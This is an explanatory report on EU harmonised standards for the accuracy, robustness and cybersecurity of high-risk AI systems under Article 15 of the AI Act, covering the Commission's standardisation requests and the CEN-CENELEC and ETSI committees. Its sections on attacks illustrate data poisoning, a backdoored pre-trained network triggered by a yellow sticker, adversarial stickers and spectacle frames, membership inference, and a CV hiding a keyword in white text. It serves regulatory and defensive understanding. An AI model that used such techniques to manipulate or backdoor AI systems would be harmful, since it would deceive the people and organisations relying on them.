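# European harmonised standards for the robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems under the AI Act

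## What a harmonised standard does and what Article 15 of the AI Act requires

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the law covered here. Its main technical duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts. Most of those duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

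Article 15 of the Act requires providers to make high-risk AI systems accurate, robust and secure against attack, but it contains no figures or test methods. The EU left those to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations that set up a joint technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of Article 15, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products that Annex I covers.

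### Essential requirements and the presumption of conformity

EU product law has worked this way since 1985. That year, the "New Approach" confined legislation to essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission recalled in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into AI standardisation. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), JTC 21's draft standard on quality management for AI providers, defines an essential requirement as one that sets a result to attain or a hazard to deal with, without specifying how to do so. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and "EN" a published one.

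In *Standard Setting*, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) use food safety as a simple example. The law requires food to be safe, and a standard can add that food of a given type is acceptable if a laboratory finds lead below a set number of parts per million in a representative sample. Someone with no training in toxicology can apply that rule. Pouget and colleagues think AI experts are unlikely to produce similar numbers, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience with settled product types.

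Article 40 gives companies their reason to follow harmonised standards. In the wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, a high-risk AI system that conforms with all or part of a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. This presumption of conformity applies only if the standard's reference has been published in the Official Journal of the EU. The European Commission says the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. This helps the company in a dispute, but the authority may still succeed.

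Harmonised standards are voluntary. Pouget and colleagues point out that a provider may interpret the legal text itself, using handbooks or lawyers, and that such advice may arrive earlier than a standard and fit the product better. But this route gives no presumption of conformity, so the provider must show for itself that its system meets the requirements. A provider that used harmonised standards can list them in its technical documentation, but Annex IV of the Act requires one that used none to describe in detail how it met the requirements. For Article 15, that provider has to choose the metrics, tests and pass marks, and defend each choice to an authority that might have chosen differently. Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated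 by a member state.

A presumption of conformity can also come from common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. Article 42 adds a route for cybersecurity alone. According to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, a system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

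### From request to citation

The Commission opens the process with a standardisation request, a formal order that specifies the parts of the law to cover and a delivery date. It refines the request with the standards bodies and other stakeholders, and member-state representatives must approve it. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, though Pouget and colleagues observe that standards bodies usually accept even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. The AI Act request covers ten areas, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

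Experts appointed by the national standards bodies then write a working draft in one of JTC 21's working groups. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and they must keep drafts and discussions confidential. A draft moves on when the experts agree, unanimously if possible and otherwise by consensus. Commission officials attend as "European Counsellors" to explain the law and flag problems early, but they have no vote and write none of the text. There were seven of them at the time of the reply to the Ombudsman.

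The Commission then checks whether a draft meets the conditions for citation, a step called the HAS (harmonised standards) assessment. In other fields it often hires outside consultants for this, but for the AI Act it chose to rely on its own AI Office and its research service, the Joint Research Centre. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025), which takes part in JTC 21, reported in December 2025 that the Commission would assess every requested AI standard before the public saw it.

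The European Commission assesses draft standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and allow an objective check of compliance. The text should not reinterpret the law, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. That last criterion suits Article 15, which concerns what a system can do and withstand. Reproducibility is harder to achieve when testing resistance to attacks, because an attacker need not follow the test procedure. When the Commission applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

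A draft that passes goes to enquiry, where national standards bodies open it to comments and then vote on it. Anyone with an interest may comment, according to slides that JTC 21's secretariat presented to a Council working party, published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Countries often ask for conflicting changes to the same clause. The working group can look for a compromise, or reject a comment and risk that country voting against the draft later. It can also drop the contested material, but under Article 40 a standard gives no presumption of conformity for what it leaves out.

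In the formal vote, the national bodies accept or reject the revised text and should propose only minor edits. If they reject it, the draft can go back for another round. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out a temporary exception for AI standards. A draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the comments from the enquiry are held over for the next version.

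CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, usually for sale. Their members must make it a national standard without altering it, a duty printed on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), another JTC 21 draft. The standard has effect under the AI Act only after the Commission has assessed the finished text against the Act and the request, and adopted a decision citing the standard in the Official Journal.

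The quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed this process. JTC 21's draft was at enquiry in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Later that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first published standard in support of the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The process took about a year from enquiry to legal effect, for a standard that covers company procedures and involves no simulated attacks.

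Citation also changes a standard's legal status. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The European Commission considers that this applies only once the Official Journal has cited a standard, and that drafts and minutes stay confidential until then to protect CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. A member state or the European Parliament can later object that a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

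### Annex ZA

A table in Annex ZA, at the back of a European standard, links the standard's clauses to the law. Its three columns list the legal requirement, the corresponding clauses, and remarks. Only normative clauses count, meaning those that state obligations ("shall") rather than guidance ("should").

In the draft quality management standard, the table shows different levels of coverage for different parts of Article 17. CEN-CENELEC lists clause 8.5 for data management, which Article 17(1)(f) of the Act requires, and adds no remark. It lists clause 8.1 for risk management, under Article 17(1)(g), but the presumption depends on the provider also using a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Article 17(2), which has providers scale their quality management to the size of their organisation, is marked "Not covered". Two warnings follow the table: the presumption lasts only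 while the standard is listed in the Official Journal, and other EU laws may apply to the same product.

Article 15 does not appear in that table, so a provider could follow every clause of the draft and gain no presumption that its product meets the Act's requirements on resisting faults or attacks. Another annex of the same draft assigns Article 15 to two other documents, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. How far a provider can rely on those standards to show compliance with Article 15 will depend on what JTC 21 writes into the Annex ZA of each and on what the Commission accepts.

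### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Accuracy is how often the outputs are right. Robustness is the ability to keep performing as intended despite errors, faults, inconsistencies and changed conditions. Cybersecurity is resilience against attempts by unauthorised parties to alter the AI system's use, outputs or performance.

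The word "appropriate" is difficult to apply because the paragraph gives no scale for judging errors. For example, a tool that misses one tumour in a hundred has the same error rate as a filter that misranks one job applicant in a hundred. Galisai (2026), in a white paper from Sapienza University of Rome, proposes that general standards define the process and the evidence a provider has to produce, and that sector-specific profiles set the thresholds. The paragraph also refers to the lifecycle, so a good result on release day is not enough if the system degrades a year later when the customer changes the cameras.

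Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with stakeholders such as metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It sets no deadline and does not oblige the Commission to adopt anything. The benchmarks and methods are to measure accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Paragraph 2 does not name cybersecurity, although paragraph 1 lists it together with accuracy and robustness.

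Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This paragraph, too, does not mention robustness or cybersecurity, but Article 13, which sets out what the instructions must contain, requires them to state the levels of both against which the provider tested the system.

On robustness, paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly where people or other systems interact with it. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan, but are free to choose other means.

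The same paragraph also covers systems that keep learning after release, because their outputs can influence their later inputs. Suppose a lender uses a model that wrongly rejects most applicants from one district, then retrains it on the loans granted. The new training data will include few borrowers from that district who repaid, so retraining may reinforce the error. Providers must eliminate such feedback loops or reduce the risk of biased outputs as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain.

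Paragraph 5 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit a vulnerability to change what the system is used for, what it produces or how well it works. The solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", a more flexible requirement than "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. For weaknesses specific to AI, the paragraph lists five things against which providers must take measures "where appropriate". These measures range from prevention and detection to response and repair. A provider therefore cannot rely only on keeping attackers out, and a successful attack does not by itself prove that the provider has breached the paragraph.

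### The attacks that paragraph 5 names

Data poisoning means manipulating the training data. For example, someone with access to a recruiter's archive could relabel rejected candidates from one school as successful hires, and a screening model trained on the archive would learn to favour that school.

Model poisoning is an attack on a pre-trained component. Few providers build everything themselves, so a provider might download a free image-recognition network and adapt it. If someone has altered that network to report an empty scene whenever a small yellow sticker is in view, the defect passes into the finished product. Ordinary tests will not reveal it because they contain no yellow stickers.

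An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. The Act also calls this model evasion. The textbook case is a stop sign with a few stickers placed so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. Unlike poisoning, this attack requires no access to the system before its release.

Confidentiality attacks extract information that should have stayed private. In membership inference, for example, an attacker submits one person's record to a diagnostic model and looks for an unusually confident answer. Such an answer suggests that the record was in the training data, and therefore that the person was a patient at the hospital that supplied the data. The Act's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mention membership inference as an attack on trained models.

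The last item, "model flaws", is odd because a flaw is not an attack. It is most sensibly read as a weakness already in the model that an outsider can discover and use. For example, if a screening model gives a high rank to any CV that names a certain university, an applicant who hears of this can, without calculating anything, add the name in white text on a white page.

The paragraph covers more than the items on the list. The recitals also refer to attacks through a system's other digital assets or the underlying computer infrastructure, so Article 15 also covers an attack that uses a stolen administrator's password, even though such an attack is not specific to AI.

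### One weakness under two headings

A stadium might use cameras to compare each arriving face with photographs of banned visitors. The Act treats such remote identification as high-risk, a category that excludes checks that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. In this example, the model computes a similarity score between 0 and 1 for every stored photograph and raises an alarm above 0.70. One banned visitor normally scores 0.80.

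One evening, low sun reflects off the visitor's glasses, the score drops to 0.65 and no alarm sounds. This is an unintended error caused by the environment, so it falls under paragraph 4, which covers robustness. The following week, the visitor wears spectacle frames printed with a pattern computed to lower the score, and it drops to 0.65 again. This is an adversarial example, so it falls under paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity. The provider could not tell from the system's log alone which paragraph applied, because the log looks the same on both evenings.

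The cause may well be the same too. If the model relies heavily on the area around the eyes, anything that disturbs that area, whether glare or a printed pattern, changes the score. Training on more faces with partly covered eyes might help against both. Other remedies help against only one. A second camera at a different angle is the kind of redundancy paragraph 4 refers to, and it deals with glare from the sun, but if it runs the same model, the printed frames may fool it as well.

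The two cases differ most in how failure is measured. Suppose that one in a thousand combinations of light and eyewear leads to a miss. In a robustness test, that is a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which a provider might reasonably defend as appropriate. But an attacker who can try out combinations at home, on a copy of the model, needs to find only one that works and can then use it at every match. The failure rate for that visitor is close to 100 per cent, which the average does not show.

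Even the line between the headings is unclear in places. The visitor is entitled to walk past the camera and becomes an unauthorised party only by trying to alter its output. A steward who uses a valid login to delete a friend's photograph is harder to classify, because paragraph 5 is about unauthorised third parties and the steward is an authorised user who works for the stadium.

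## The Commission's standardisation request, 2022 to 2025

The European Commission requested standards on robustness and cybersecurity before Article 15 of the AI Act became law. It proposed the Act in April 2021 and adopted its first standardisation request, M/593 (Commission reference C(2023) 3215), on 22 May 2023, while the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the text. A second request, M/613 (C(2025) 3871), replaced the first on 23 June 2025.

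### From the first draft to M/613

CEN and CENELEC set up a focus group on AI in December 2018, two and a half years before JTC 21, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website. In February 2022 the Commission listed AI among the year's urgent subjects for standardisation, and on 20 May it issued a first draft of the request. The Commission wanted standards to be available when the Act began to apply, then expected at the end of 2024 or the beginning of 2025, according to *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request* (CEN-CENELEC).

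The European Commission's second draft, *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), followed on 5 December 2022 and set a deadline of 31 January 2025. The final decision, titled in German *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), gave CEN and CENELEC three more months. A month before the Commission adopted it, *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, called a two-year timetable ambitious and possibly unrealistic.

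The Commission could not yet request harmonised standards because the AI Act was not in force. Its request, M/593, covered "European standards or European standardisation deliverables", where "deliverables" means other technical documents such as specifications. Even a standard finished by the April 2025 deadline would have needed a further decision before the Commission could cite it.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission responded on 14 January 2025 with its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), which moved the dates and replaced the annex on content. By June it had decided that the changes were too extensive for an amendment. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) therefore repeals M/593 and replaces it with M/613, which is legally a new request, although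 CEN-CENELEC and the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *M/613* still call it an amendment.

| | Draft, December 2022 | M/593, May 2023 | M/613, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards due | 31 January 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Final report due | 31 January 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Progress reports | every six months | every six months | every three months |
| Work programme due | four months after adoption | four months after notification | update two months after notification |
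| Request expires | 30 November 2025 | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 |

The deadline in M/613 is hard to take literally. The Commission adopted the new request 54 days after the old deadline had passed and 69 days before the new one, 31 August. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work programme, and if they used all of that time, they would have had about a week left to finish the standards. The Commission probably chose 31 August in its January draft, when the date was more than seven months away, and kept it while the decision went through five months of procedure.

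The expiry date moved further than the deadline, so the gap between them grew from ten months in M/593 to eighteen in M/613. Even so, M/613 expires nine months before the Article 15 duties start to apply to Annex III systems.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in the annexes

Annex I of the request lists ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment. In 2025 the Commission kept this list but asked for a harmonised standard for the first nine subjects, with other deliverables only "if necessary", so a technical specification on robustness or cybersecurity would no longer be enough by itself.

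Annex II describes the content of the standards. In December 2022, the European Commission proposed that the accuracy standard should ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and allow providers to declare their metrics and results. Under M/613, the standard must require providers to select and declare metrics, measure them reliably and validate that they are effective, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

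Both texts define accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for, and both distinguish this from statistical accuracy. The distinction is useful because, if one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a program that never reports one is right 99 per cent of the time but useless to a hospital. Both texts also call for metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system, where justified. The request has no such clause for robustness or cybersecurity.

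For robustness, the December 2022 draft lists matters that the standard should take into consideration: sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies; the system's interactions with its environment; and feedback loops in systems that keep learning. In M/613, the European Commission replaced this list with a duty to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4). This is a stronger demand than "taking into consideration", and it adds redundancy and fail-safe plans, which the draft left out. Neither the new wording nor Article 15(4) provides a way to measure robustness.

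The cybersecurity item changed most. StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, a page from an EU-backed programme for standards experts, reproduces the earlier wording. CEN and CENELEC were to provide organisational and technical solutions against "malicious third parties", including measures to prevent and control attacks, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, on AI-specific assets. The text also covered attacks through other digital assets or the underlying IT infrastructure.

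M/613 replaces all this with a single sentence, which again requires comprehensive coverage, this time of Article 15(5). The reference to that article adds model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and model flaws to the two earlier examples, and adds detection, response and repair to the earlier measures of prevention and control. The Act's word "unauthorised" replaces "malicious" and is easier to apply, because an assessor can usually establish whether someone had permission but not what they intended. The item itself no longer mentions attacks on infrastructure, which now appear only in the Act's recitals. CEN and CENELEC must take those recitals fully into consideration.

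Both versions also link the item to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of software and connected devices. In 2022 that law was still a proposal. M/613 refers to the adopted regulation and requires the AI standard to take "due account" of its essential requirements, without making them part of the AI Act.

Under M/613, CEN and CENELEC must keep the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity coherent, so that together they support the consistent performance that Article 15(1) requires. In a case like the stadium camera, where glare and printed spectacle frames can cause errors through the same weakness, the robustness and cybersecurity standards should at least not give the provider conflicting instructions. The Commission left the standards bodies to decide how to achieve this coherence.

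### Verifiable criteria, the state of the art and technical options

Of the other clauses in Annex II, which apply to every standard, the most important for Article 15 concerns testing. Under M/613, harmonised standards must include, "where applicable", methods for verification, validation and testing, together with "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable ways to assess compliance. The December 2022 draft had almost the same list, but with the qualifier "to the necessary extent and taking into account the state of the art". Both versions leave room for argument. A drafter who thinks a property can't yet be tested in a repeatable way can argue that the clause is not applicable to it.

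In its January 2025 draft, the European Commission wrote that detailed specifications for high-risk AI, such as test methods or equivalent "verifiable and reproducible approaches", were being developed for the first time on the basis of product safety law. It gave this as one reason why the matter was difficult, particularly for risks to fundamental rights. On this point, the adopted text says only that the subject is technically complex and novel.

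The request also limits how advanced the requirements have to be. It defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice. This does not necessarily include experimental research. CEN and CENELEC therefore need not require a defence against adversarial examples that has worked only in a few laboratory papers. The definition is less helpful when a threat is well known but has no accepted defence, because Article 15(5) still applies and the drafters have little settled practice to write down.

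The wording on technical options became firmer between the December 2022 draft and M/613. A footnote in the draft suggested that specifications "should" cover a range of solutions from which a manufacturer could choose according to the system's purpose. M/613 moved this into the main text and made it a requirement. Where standards cannot address each purpose separately, they "shall" cover such a range as a minimum. Guidance on how to choose remains optional.

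This choice is compatible with objective criteria only if the standard specifies the test separately from the defence. One provider of stadium cameras might train its model on altered faces, and another might add a detector for printed patterns. An assessor can compare the two systems if both are tested with the same attacks and judged by the same acceptance criterion (the pass condition fixed in advance). If the standard only lists defences, the assessor can confirm that the provider picked one but not that it works. M/613 does not specify which kind of standard JTC 21 should write.

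Under the request, a clause that only refers the reader to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. JTC 21 therefore cannot cover Article 15(5) just by telling providers to follow an existing information security standard. It may base its standards on international ones only if those are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

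### Why the request went to CEN and CENELEC and not to ETSI

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which counts security among its specialities, is one of three bodies that EU law recognises as writers of European standards, along with CEN and CENELEC. Table.Media's *AI* (2022) reported in May that the first draft of the request named all three. *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Frost, 2022) confirmed this. Frost, who chaired ETSI's coordination group on AI, wrote that ETSI, like CEN and CENELEC, had told the Commission that the work fell within its competence. ETSI planned to assign the resulting work to its own technical committees.

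By December 2022 the Commission had dropped ETSI from the request's addressees, and it did not explain why in any of its texts. It noted in M/593 that CEN and CENELEC considered the work within their competence, but this does not distinguish them from ETSI. In a later recital, it credited ETSI with earlier work and specific expertise in areas such as security. The EU's standardisation regulation allows the Commission to address a request to one body or several.

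The nearest thing to an official reason for leaving ETSI out of the December 2022 draft is a general objection, not specific to AI, in the Commission's standardisation strategy of February 2022. The Commission objected that decision-making in the standards bodies, "in particular in ETSI", gave certain corporate interests uneven voting power, and that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. Hennessy and Mügge quote the passage in *European standardization in flux* and explain that companies can join ETSI directly, whereas CEN and CENELEC work through national standards bodies. An amendment to the standardisation regulation, dated 14 December 2022, nine days after the draft went out, reserved decisions on requested standards for those national bodies.

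That draft contains traces of the same concern. CEN and CENELEC were to report any "undue interference" aimed at jeopardising the Commission's policy objectives, which included "digital sovereignty". Neither phrase appears in the adopted recitals.

Press and think-tank accounts explicitly link ETSI's exclusion to the voting dispute. ActuIA, an AI news site, reported the exclusion alongside the Commission's criticism that ETSI was open to non-European influence and slow to reform. CEPS reported that observers saw the exclusion as a way to reduce the influence of foreign companies. Hennessy and Mügge write that the Commission "deliberately demoted" ETSI, but their source is a Euractiv news report from December 2022. The voting dispute is a plausible motive and the dates fit, but no public Commission document confirms that it was the reason for excluding ETSI from this request.

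Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, asked the Commission to reconsider leaving out ETSI. It argued that this would exclude the telecommunications sector, which already used AI to manage its networks and whose experts work in ETSI. It also thought the governance problem was nearly solved. ETSI had presented new procedures to its General Assembly in November 2022 and planned to vote on them in March 2023, and it usually decided by consensus anyway. Bitkom suggested that the Commission give ETSI the request on condition that ETSI reformed in time.

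This was a reasonable compromise, and later events weaken the case for refusing it. According to Hennessy and Mügge, ETSI changed its rules so that only national standards bodies take part in developing harmonised standards. In February 2025 the Commission addressed its request on the Cyber Resilience Act, *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), to all three bodies. Four months later it again left ETSI out of the AI request, M/613. Distrust of ETSI's voting rules can hardly explain that second decision. Continuity is a better explanation, because M/613 carried on work that JTC 21 had been doing under M/593 for two years.

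In June 2026, *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap* (Preiss and Newman, 2026) reported that ETSI's head, Jan Ellsberger, was still looking for a bigger role in AI. Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes* reports ETSI's view that its structure already combines openness and speed with European safeguards.

The request gives ETSI a fairly weak right to be heard. The European Commission's December 2022 draft would have obliged CEN and CENELEC to consult ETSI while they prepared the work programme. The three bodies would have explored how ETSI could contribute to the cybersecurity standard and to the security aspects of the other nine subjects. If they failed to agree, the work programme would have had to include the reasons. The articles of M/593 replaced this with a duty to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate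 and to report on doing so.

M/613 keeps that duty and applies it to cybersecurity, sector-specific specifications, and testing and validation procedures. CEN and CENELEC must also "endeavour" to set up suitable forms of cooperation. They need not adopt anything ETSI has written, including its standards on AI security, and ETSI cannot veto what they produce.

### What the request binds the standards bodies to do

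A standards body has one month to accept or refuse a request, and CEN and CENELEC accepted M/593. If they had refused the later request, M/613, the earlier one was meant to stay in force. The clause that provides for this cites decision C(2019) 4281, apparently by mistake, since the same clause in the January draft had the right number.

By accepting the request, CEN and CENELEC agreed to draft the listed documents by the deadline and to follow Annex II. They must name the technical body responsible for each document, give the Commission access to their overall project plan, and warn it promptly of serious problems. Their reports must show how they involved small companies and civil society, how they ensured conformity with fundamental rights and data protection law, and how they used their "best efforts" to meet the Act's objectives. M/613 requires these reports every three months, but the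 Commission told the Ombudsman that the interval was six months, which was the rule under M/593.

Neither decision contains a penalty for missing the deadline. The Commission can set a new date, as it did in 2025, or write common specifications itself. Late delivery is one of the grounds for common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act, provided that no suitable harmonised standard has been cited in the Official Journal or is about to be.

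The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard. It accepts that it has no power to interfere with technical content as long as the drafting follows EU law and the result matches the Act, but in practice this limit is less clear. Members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge in interviews that Commission officials had objected to drafts that departed from the Act. The two researchers treat this with caution because few people would speak to them, and none on the record. The Commission has said publicly that it is involved "much more than usual".

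The European Commission also has some influence through funding. It has awarded CEN-CENELEC several grants for developing the AI Act standards. Hennessy and Mügge list such funding as one way to put pressure on standards bodies, and note that ETSI's funding from the EU and the European Free Trade Association fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, without a public explanation. In principle, the EU could also withdraw a body's legal recognition, but it would then need someone else to write the standards.

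The Commission's strongest power over a harmonised standard is to refuse to cite it in the Official Journal, which is more effective against a poor standard than a late one. Each refusal also makes providers wait longer for a presumption of conformity, so the Commission has a reason to settle disagreements with JTC 21 while the standard is still a draft.

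## How the work was divided between AI committees and security bodies

CEN and CENELEC gave the standards for Article 15 to JTC 21, which assigned the one on accuracy and robustness to its working group 4 (WG 4) and the one on cybersecurity to working group 5 (WG 5). Meanwhile, information security specialists were writing about the same attacks on AI systems in separate committees. ETSI published a European standard on AI security in December 2025, five months before WG 5's draft reached enquiry, and the international organisations ISO and IEC published a guide to threats against AI systems in October 2026. Providers can use both documents today, but neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

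### The committees and their output

JTC 21's task is to write AI standards that primarily support EU law and to consider adopting suitable international ones, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. In *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (2025), JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben, counted about 200 experts from some 25 countries in the committee and more than 1,000 at national level.

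WG 4's official subject is "foundational and societal aspects". JTC 21 treats robustness as one part of trustworthiness, which also includes transparency, for example. By November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the committee had approved new scopes for WG 4's two-part trustworthiness framework. Part 1, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. WG 4 also had projects on AI's environmental impact and on the competence of professional AI ethicists. While WG 4 was writing the robustness requirements, WG 3, the engineering group, followed the international work on methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

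WG 5 wrote its standard from scratch. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, a page from the British standards body, reproduces the original proposal, which lists the Commission's draft request of May 2022 and the March 2024 text of the AI Act as its two sources and no existing security standard as a starting point. Work began in autumn 2024, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026).

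WG 5 works with ETSI, ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and JTC 13 (the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity and data protection). ETSI, which the Commission had left out of the request, contributes under what Hallensleben lists as "Mode 4", in which one organisation leads and the other sends observers who may speak but not vote.

ISO and IEC also separate AI from security, with two subcommittees of their joint committee on information technology: SC 42 for AI and SC 27 for information security. CEN and CENELEC can adopt the resulting standards under agreements with ISO and IEC. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) explains that when adopting these standards, JTC 21 draws mainly on SC 42 and JTC 13 mainly on SC 27.

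ETSI started earlier than JTC 21. Its industry specification group on securing AI, ISG SAI, had been active since 2019 and by March 2023 had published five reports, on subjects such as the data supply chain and the role of hardware. The group did preparatory work, identifying problems that later standards might address. A full technical committee, TC SAI, now does ETSI's standards work in this field. According to a presentation by Cadzow (2025), its documents include a set of AI definitions aligned with those of CEN and ISO.

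| Body | Remit | Work that bears on Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, WG 4 | Foundational and societal aspects of AI | prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness |
| JTC 21, WG 5 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | prEN 18282 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 13 | Cybersecurity and data protection | European versions of SC 27 standards; the EN 40000 series for the Cyber Resilience Act |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | AI | ISO/IEC 22989 on terms; the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness |
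| ISO/IEC SC 27 | Information security | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 on security management and controls; ISO/IEC 27090 |
| ETSI ISG SAI, later TC SAI | Security of AI | Reports on threats and mitigations; EN 304 223 |

The remits of the AI committees and security bodies overlap. For example, in November 2025 ETUC listed a specification on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, among the documents that SC 42, the AI subcommittee, was developing.

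### ENISA's study of March 2023

Bezombes and colleagues wrote their study for ENISA two months before the Commission adopted M/593. They listed published, unfinished and planned standards, and checked how well these protected the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. They then checked how well the standards covered broader qualities, such as oversight and traceability, and the requirements of the draft AI Act. They concentrated on machine learning and on the organisations whose standards could become harmonised.

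This was a review of documents and involved no testing of AI systems. Drafts from outside those organisations were almost impossible to obtain, and many could be judged only by their titles.

They mainly argued that AI is essentially software, so software security standards can be applied to it with guidance. They thought ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27002 and the quality management standard ISO 9001 could reduce many of the risks. One of their examples was data poisoning, a form of data manipulation. Quality assurance standards already address data manipulation but do not mention AI, so guidance could explain how they apply to poisoning.

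The argument works well for a stolen password or an unprotected archive of training data, but it is weaker for adversarial examples. When the stadium camera misses a visitor in printed spectacle frames, there may be no faulty code to fix and no intruder to lock out, because the model is applying what it learned. Bezombes and colleagues recognised this difficulty, writing that machine learning models accept too many inputs for exhaustive testing and that a small change in an input can cause a large change in the output. They also noted that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO 9001 concerns an organisation, while the right security measures depend on each system.

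The gaps they found were mostly in measurement and testing. Existing standards had incomplete metrics for properties such as robustness and did not fully cover how to trace data and AI components through their life cycles. None adequately covered the skills that auditors and testers of AI systems need. Defences against adversarial examples and data poisoning were still at the research stage, and results from different studies were often impossible to compare. The authors warned that this could leave a gap in the standards for Article 15, whose draft text already named both attacks.

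Bezombes and colleagues also described how the work was divided in 2023, when JTC 13 dealt with cybersecurity in the narrow sense of protecting systems against attacks and JTC 21 dealt with trustworthiness. That division did not last. They thought it would be inefficient, and even counterproductive, for the AI and security committees to write separate standards for the same characteristics, and they recommended formal links between them. WG 5 is such a link, although it belongs to the AI committee.

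Even with a joint group for cybersecurity, work on cybersecurity can still duplicate work on robustness. The ENISA study treated cybersecurity as one aspect of robustness, whereas the AI Act lists them separately and JTC 21 has assigned them to different groups. According to ETUC, by November 2025 WG 5 had finished discussing with the other working groups how to keep their texts consistent, and had given its draft to JTC 21's leadership and the Commission for a preview.

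### ISO/IEC 27090

SC 27 began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022. The final draft in March 2026 was ISO/IEC's *Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems* (2026). The published version, ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), came out on 14 October 2026 without "guidance" in its title, but its purpose is still to inform. According to its scope, it aims to help organisations understand the consequences of threats specific to AI and describes how to detect and mitigate those threats. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

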